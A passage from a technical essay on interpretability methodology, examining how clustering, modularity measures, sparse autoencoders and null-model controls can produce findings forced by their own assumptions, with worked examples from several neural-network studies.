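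Gordon and colleagues built a graph connecting tokens with similar lists and searched it for sets with low conductance, the share of a set's connection weight that leaves it. They removed each set before searching again, so no token could be in more than one of the 510 resulting clusters. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for emphasis were in different clusters, while "will", "must" and "should" after a subject were in the same cluster. About half of the clusters matched an SAE feature in a related model with 70 million parameters.

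The same sets of tokens were tested in larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, by rebuilding the graph from each model's susceptibilities. In every model, the clusters had conductances well below 1, while random sets had values near 1. Tokens that one small model treated alike therefore tended to stay close together in models up to a hundred times larger.

The old groups remain partly separate in this test, but that doesn't show that the larger models would produce the same groups. When Gordon and colleagues clustered the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. They suggest that susceptibilities are harder to estimate in larger models, and that these models may respond to more patterns at once, which would blur the clusters. Here the groups persist to some extent while their number changes, which is the opposite of what happened with the subcomponents.

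Random sets of tokens are also an easy baseline to beat. Many clusters contain a single repeated token, such as the exponent 2, and any model that treats identical tokens alike would keep such a cluster together. A stricter test would compare each of these clusters with random sets of the same token in other contexts. If the asterisks for multiplication stayed closer together than asterisks in general, the larger models would be separating them by function too.

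The clusters may be stable across the Pythia models because all the models learned from the same collection of text, the Pile. Gordon and colleagues interpret the clusters as patterns in the data to which the models respond, and two networks could respond to the same pattern through different mechanisms. Stability across these models is therefore better evidence about what they learned to distinguish than about how their neurons or weights divide into parts.

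## When the method's assumptions produce the finding

A result can also be stable because the method allows no other. Spectral clustering with k = 12 returns twelve groups for a network with twelve parts, for a network with none, and for a table of random numbers. Bayes' rule shows why the twelve groups are then no evidence of structure. If S is the hypothesis that the network has the structure and R is the result,

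odds of S after R = odds of S before R × P(R | S) / P(R | not S).

If a method gives the result R for every network, R has probability 1 whether or not the network has the structure that R is taken to show, so observing R doesn't change the odds that the structure is there. Agglomerative clustering always produces a tree, and an SAE that keeps a fixed number of features active on each input always has the same sparsity. Citing the tree or the sparsity as a discovery about the network is circular.

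The method makes other results likely but not inevitable. For example, an SAE's training objective often rewards splitting broad features into narrower ones, though it does not require it. Suppose that narrow features appear 95 per cent of the time if the network uses narrow concepts, and 80 per cent of the time if it does not. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that the network uses narrow concepts should then be only about 54 per cent confident after finding narrow features.

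The method leaves some results open, such as which neurons end up together and how the model behaves without them. One study can contain both forced and open results. Golechha and colleagues trained their Gemma model to separate its groups, so the separation was forced. Whether the groups would specialise was still open, and they turned out not to.

### Two ways for neurons to be alike

Before a method can group neurons, someone has to define when two of them are alike. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested how much the definition matters. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, discarded 21 with low accuracy, and grouped the 64 neurons in each hidden layer using four basic measures of similarity:

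- Two neurons are similar if their activations vary together across images.
- They are similar if changes to the same pixels affect both.
- They are similar if changing either one moves the network's ten output scores in the same way.
- They are similar if the effect of one neuron on the network's error depends on the activation of the other.

The first two measures concern what drives a neuron, and the last two concern what it does. For neurons i and j with activations hᵢ and hⱼ, the first and third are

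|average of (hᵢ − mean hᵢ)(hⱼ − mean hⱼ)| and |average of Σₒ (∂yₒ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₒ/∂hⱼ)|,

where the averages run over images and yₒ is the score for digit o. Lange and colleagues used each measure with and without rescaling, which made eight in all. They then maximised modularity in every case, so differences between groupings of the same layer came almost entirely from the measure.

The researchers had expected the measures to broadly agree. Groupings based on inputs resembled each other, as did groupings based on outputs, but the input-based groupings agreed little with the output-based ones.

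Suppose neurons A and B respond to a loop at the top of a digit, while C and D respond to a vertical stroke. A and C raise the score for 9, and B and D lower the score for 4. Grouping by inputs gives {A, B} and {C, D}, and grouping by outputs gives {A, C} and {B, D}. No two neurons share a group in both cases, yet both groupings are accurate. A claim to have found a network's modules is therefore incomplete without an account of what the members of a module share.

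Lange and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks. Much of the agreement among the output measures was already present in these networks, so it reflects the architecture and the measures more than anything learned in training. The input measures agreed with one another only after training.

A higher modularity score can reflect more redundancy rather than a clearer division of labour. In Lange and colleagues' experiments, dropout raised the scores more than any other form of regularisation but hardly changed the number of clusters. The scores rose because neurons within a cluster became near-copies of each other. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may explain why dropout also made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable.

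Methods that cluster by weights usually assume that a module has dense connections inside it. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, rejected this premise because neurons in the same layer do not connect to each other. Within one layer, all of a group's connection weight leaves the group, so every partition into k groups has a normalised cut of exactly k, and the score cannot be used to choose among them.

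They instead grouped neurons by their connections to the neighbouring layers, and did so again in their 2018 mixture model. This replaces one assumption with another. The method treats each weight as a link that is either present or absent, depending on the weight's absolute size, so a neuron that raises an output can look identical to one that lowers it.

Filan and colleagues clustered whole networks, where groups can span several layers and have internal connections. Assuming that groups are densely connected makes sense there, but it favours chains of neurons that feed one another over sets of neurons that do the same job in parallel.

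### Concepts that a sparse autoencoder cannot isolate

SAEs build in assumptions about the shape of concepts. In a standard SAE, a feature is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, so all the inputs that activate it lie on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts form clusters at positions 1, 2 and 3 along a line, a feature can be active on only the first cluster or only the third, but not on only the second. A larger dictionary does not help, because every added feature has a flat boundary too.

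Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, derived such limits for three common designs and built a fourth, SpaDE, to avoid some of them. SpaDE activates features according to an input's distance from learned reference points.

| Design | When one feature can isolate a concept | Can the number of active features vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | A flat boundary separates the concept from the rest | Yes |
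| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | A flat boundary separates the concept from the rest | Yes |
| TopK | The concept occupies its own range of directions | No |
| SpaDE | The concept is far from the others | Yes |

In tests on two-dimensional artificial clusters that stood for concepts, the standard and JumpReLU SAEs had features that detected an easily separated cluster perfectly (an F1 score of 1), but they scored no more than 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could isolate. SpaDE scored 1 on both.

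A second test used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK SAEs explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when the number of active features per input exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. Any single setting was therefore either too small for the most complex cluster or larger than the simplest one needed.

These tests show that the common designs can miss concepts of certain shapes, but not how often networks contain such concepts. They also favour SpaDE, which Hindupur and colleagues designed for the same two properties they planted. Tests on real activations from an image model gave some support, since SpaDE had a perfect detector for four of ten classes of photograph. But the study covered only concepts that exclude one another, and SpaDE sometimes divided a single planted cluster into several.

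Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of the same design can agree on every feature and still miss the same concept, because they share the same limits. Comparing different designs is therefore a better test than stability within one design, although a feature that only one design finds may still be real.

### Concepts with no correct number of pieces

Some concepts vary continuously, so their activations form a curve or surface instead of a cluster. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call these shapes concept manifolds. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found curved arrangements for temperatures, ages, colours and years, and a circle for the days of the week. When they moved the activations gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the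 arrangement.

An SAE can represent a circle in two ways. In the first, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a few features span the plane containing the circle. These features are active all the way round, and their strengths give the position on the circle. In the second, each feature covers one arc.

With tiles, no number is correct. Suppose that the activations spread evenly around a circle centred on zero, and that n features each cover an equal arc and point to its middle. If the strength of each feature can vary, the share of the variance that they miss is

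½ × [1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n)].

| Number of features | Variance missed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% |
| 7 | 6.4% |
| 14 | 1.7% |
| 28 | 0.4% |

The error shrinks steadily as the number of features n grows, roughly as 1/n², and no n stands out. Seven is a natural choice for the days of the week because they have seven names, but ages and temperatures have no obvious number of features. If a researcher reports fourteen temperature features, that number mostly reflects the size of the dictionary and the penalty on active features.

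Rotating all the tiles by the same angle leaves the error unchanged, so the positions of the boundaries are also arbitrary. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that equally good tilings may help explain why SAEs with different seeds learn different features. For a simple circle, the effect is too small to explain this. With seven tiles, the nearest tile in another run is never more than 25.7 degrees away, which is a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Comparisons with a threshold of 0.7 would count every tile as a match. The explanation works only if the manifolds curve through more dimensions, or if the features span the same space along different axes.

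To check which representation SAEs use, Bhalla and colleagues planted 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in artificial data and trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on it. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active features per input. With fewer, they broke the manifolds into pieces. With more, they spread each manifold over many redundant features, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. So the same planted structure looked different depending on a setting the researcher chose.

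In Llama, five SAE designs all needed many more features to represent a manifold than the manifold had dimensions. Most represented years through a mix of features for the final digit, which activated every ten years, and features for the decade. No single feature showed that years form a continuous sequence.

To recover whole manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues looked for features whose activity depends on one another. They fitted a model that gives each pair of features a coupling, which measures how the two depend on each other after allowing for how often each is active and for the influence of the other features. Features that are active together have positive couplings, while features that cover different parts of a manifold and replace one another have negative ones. Either sign indicates a shared manifold. The method recovered the known groups for temperature, colour and political bias,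 and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions did not separate the known manifolds. But the couplings form a graph, and dividing it into groups again requires choosing how fine the groups should be.

### Four groups of tasks in a language model

Fixing a number in advance does not make a whole study circular, because other parts may not depend on that number. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models divide their work as the human brain does. They studied six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different brain networks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning, 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning.

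1. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.
2. A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by the sensitivity of the answer to that neuron. For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons.
3. The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons they share, divided by the number that either uses.
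4. The researchers linked each task to the five tasks most similar to it, built a tree by average linkage, and cut it into four groups.

The adjusted Rand index between these groups and the four domains was 0.78. The cut guaranteed four groups, but not that they would match the domains. When Han and colleagues assigned the domain labels to tasks at random, they almost never got a match this close.

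The index is nevertheless weak evidence for the number four. The next table shows what it would be for groupings that merge or split some domains but otherwise follow them perfectly.

| Grouping | Number of groups | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and social reasoning merged | 3 | 0.82 |
| Arithmetic separate from logic and code | 5 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic, logic and code all separate | 6 | 0.65 |

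A model that did not distinguish between physical and social reasoning could therefore score higher than the real result. Han and colleagues do not report splits into any other number of groups, which would show whether four groups fit best.

Their other evidence does not use the cut. Tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. The researchers also took the neurons for one task and replaced their activations during another task with those from the prompt that had a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they were not. These comparisons use the four labels, which come from neuroscience, but nothing guaranteed that the differences would be large. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell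 by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The cutoff of 0.1 per cent affects the conclusion more than the number four does. With the top 5 per cent of neurons, overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them, so the domains look much less separate. Even at 0.1 per cent, the domains are only relatively separate, because tasks from different domains overlap about sixty times as much as two random sets of that size, which would overlap by only about 0.05 per cent.

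Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording, which could produce the groups by itself. Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures, and the best measure matched the domains with an index of 0.39. They also ran the full analysis on GPT-2, which fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

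The GPT-2 result shows that the prompts and the procedure do not produce the four domains in every model. But GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair, so there was little difference for the scores in step 2 to measure. A larger model whose answers do change between the prompts might still use some neurons because of a shared format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question. Putting social questions into that template would separate the effect of the format from that of the reasoning.

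### Two groups of languages for each neuron

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the number of groups at two but adds a test that most neurons fail. For each MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, the method compares the distributions of activations in seven languages, measuring the overlap of two distributions as the area they share, from 0 to 1. Of the 63 ways to divide the languages into two groups, it picks the one that minimises the largest overlap between languages in opposite groups. It keeps the neuron only if that overlap is at most 0.40, and labels the neuron with the languages in the smaller group.

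The method gives every neuron two groups, so having two groups does not distinguish one neuron from another. Passing the threshold is informative, and only 3,626 of 458,752 neurons passed. However, the threshold is a percentile of the overlaps in the same model, so the count depends on the percentile chosen and is not itself a finding. In a smaller model, raising the percentile from 1.5 to 5 increased the number of selected neurons from 3,885 to 12,444.

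The study checks whether two groups are too few by looking for another split inside the larger group. Only 50 of the selected neurons, or 1.4 per cent, had one that met the threshold. A neuron with three clearly separate groups always passes the original test, because separating one group from the other two meets the threshold. Fixing the number of groups at two therefore affects a neuron's label much more than whether the method selects it. The study does not look for splits inside the smaller group, which contains more than one language for 654 of the neurons.

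A neuron can distinguish languages without dividing them into groups. Suppose its activations have a bell-shaped distribution in each language, and the averages rise in equal steps of 1.5 standard deviations from one language to the next. Neighbouring languages overlap by 0.45, so every possible split separates at least one pair whose overlap exceeds 0.40, and the method rejects the neuron. Yet the first and last languages are nine standard deviations apart and barely overlap. The method's output cannot show a gradual change, a limitation it shares with a sparse dictionary on a circle.

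The choice of languages also partly explains why the study found so few neurons for Chinese alone. It found 27, and altering them had almost no effect on how well the model predicted Chinese text. Another 232 neurons separated Chinese and Japanese from the other five languages, and altering those had a large effect on how well the model predicted both. Without Japanese in the study, each of these 232 neurons would have had a split that met the same threshold and separated only Chinese.

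### What each control can rule out

A null model removes the structure in question and keeps everything else that could affect the result. What it keeps determines which explanations a comparison can rule out.

| Control | Explanation it can exclude | Assumption it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled weights | The sizes of the weights produce the score | The measure of similarity and the ban on overlap |
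| Shuffled or random groups | Any groups of the same sizes would do | Whether a different grouping would do better |
| Untrained networks | The architecture and the input data produce the result | Whether the trained network uses the parts |
| Planted structure | The method cannot find this structure, or finds it where it is absent | Whether real networks resemble the planted data |
| Interventions on new data | The parts only describe the data used to find them | Whether other parts would predict the effects as well |

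The comparison is fair only if the researcher repeats the whole analysis on each null model, including any choice of settings. Suppose the researcher tries ten values of k on the real network and reports the best result. If each value has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To correct this, the researcher would also try all ten values on each shuffled network and keep the best result.

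The number of null models also limits how strong the evidence can be. Filan and colleagues compared each network with 50 shuffles in 2021, so a network with no special arrangement of weights would have a 1 in 51 chance of scoring better than all of them. That result also doesn't show the size of the difference, which was small for some of their networks.

The ablation test by Hod and colleagues compares the importance of each cluster with that of 19 random groups of neurons. By chance, a cluster would be more important than all 19 about 1 time in 20. This happened more often than that, although clusters based on the weights of one CIFAR-10 network were less important than random groups on average. Specialisation could explain both results if a few clusters do essential jobs and the rest do minor ones. Alternatively, the method might have grouped unimportant neurons together. Comparing clusters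 with random groups cannot distinguish these explanations, but testing which inputs each ablation affects could.

In the study by Shilov and colleagues, coverage is evidence for the particular grouping only to the extent that it exceeds the coverage of shuffled groups. That excess does not favour disjoint groups over overlapping ones, because the shuffled groups were also disjoint.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights and scored features by how well an automatically written description predicts where a feature is active. The scores were often similar to those for trained models, so a high average score, which is the usual evidence for an SAE, does not show that the SAE has found something the model learned.

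One likely reason is that a random transformer still receives real text. Each token enters the network as its own vector, so an SAE can recover an easily described feature for a common word even if the network has learned nothing about that word. Defenders of SAEs can reply that training adds more abstract features, which an average score hides. Heap and colleagues later recommended measuring how abstract features are and routinely using random networks as a baseline. The comparison also doesn't show that word features in a trained model are false, since the model may well use them.

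Experiments with planted structure test the method rather than the network. A method that recovers 48 planted manifolds might also wrongly identify manifolds among independent features, so, as with Matryoshka SAEs, it also needs to be tested on data without planted parts.

Interventions come closest to testing whether the network uses the parts, especially on data not used to find them. The study of language neurons selected its neurons on one set of Wikipedia text and tested them on separate text. It replaced each neuron's activation with its average in the other languages, which raised the model's loss on the neuron's own language by 1.198 on average. Shifting random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations raised that loss by only 0.013, and raised the loss on the other languages equally. So the size of the change to the activations cannot explain the effect.

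The result of an intervention also depends on an assumption about which value should replace the neurons' activations. Setting the English neurons to zero raised the loss by 0.011, while setting them to their average activations on other languages raised it by 1.466. Most of these neurons have slightly negative activations on English text, so zero is close to their normal value. A researcher who used only zero ablation would have concluded that the English neurons do nothing.

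Interventions can also test the number of parts, if different numbers lead to different predictions. Han and colleagues measured how the neurons for each task affect every other task. Someone could hold out some of these measurements, use the rest to sort the tasks into two, three, four or more groups, and predict each held-out effect from the average for its pair of groups. If four groups gave the best predictions, the number would no longer depend on the decision about where to cut the tree. If the predictions were about equally good from three groups to eight, the data would give no reason to prefer any of those numbers over the others.
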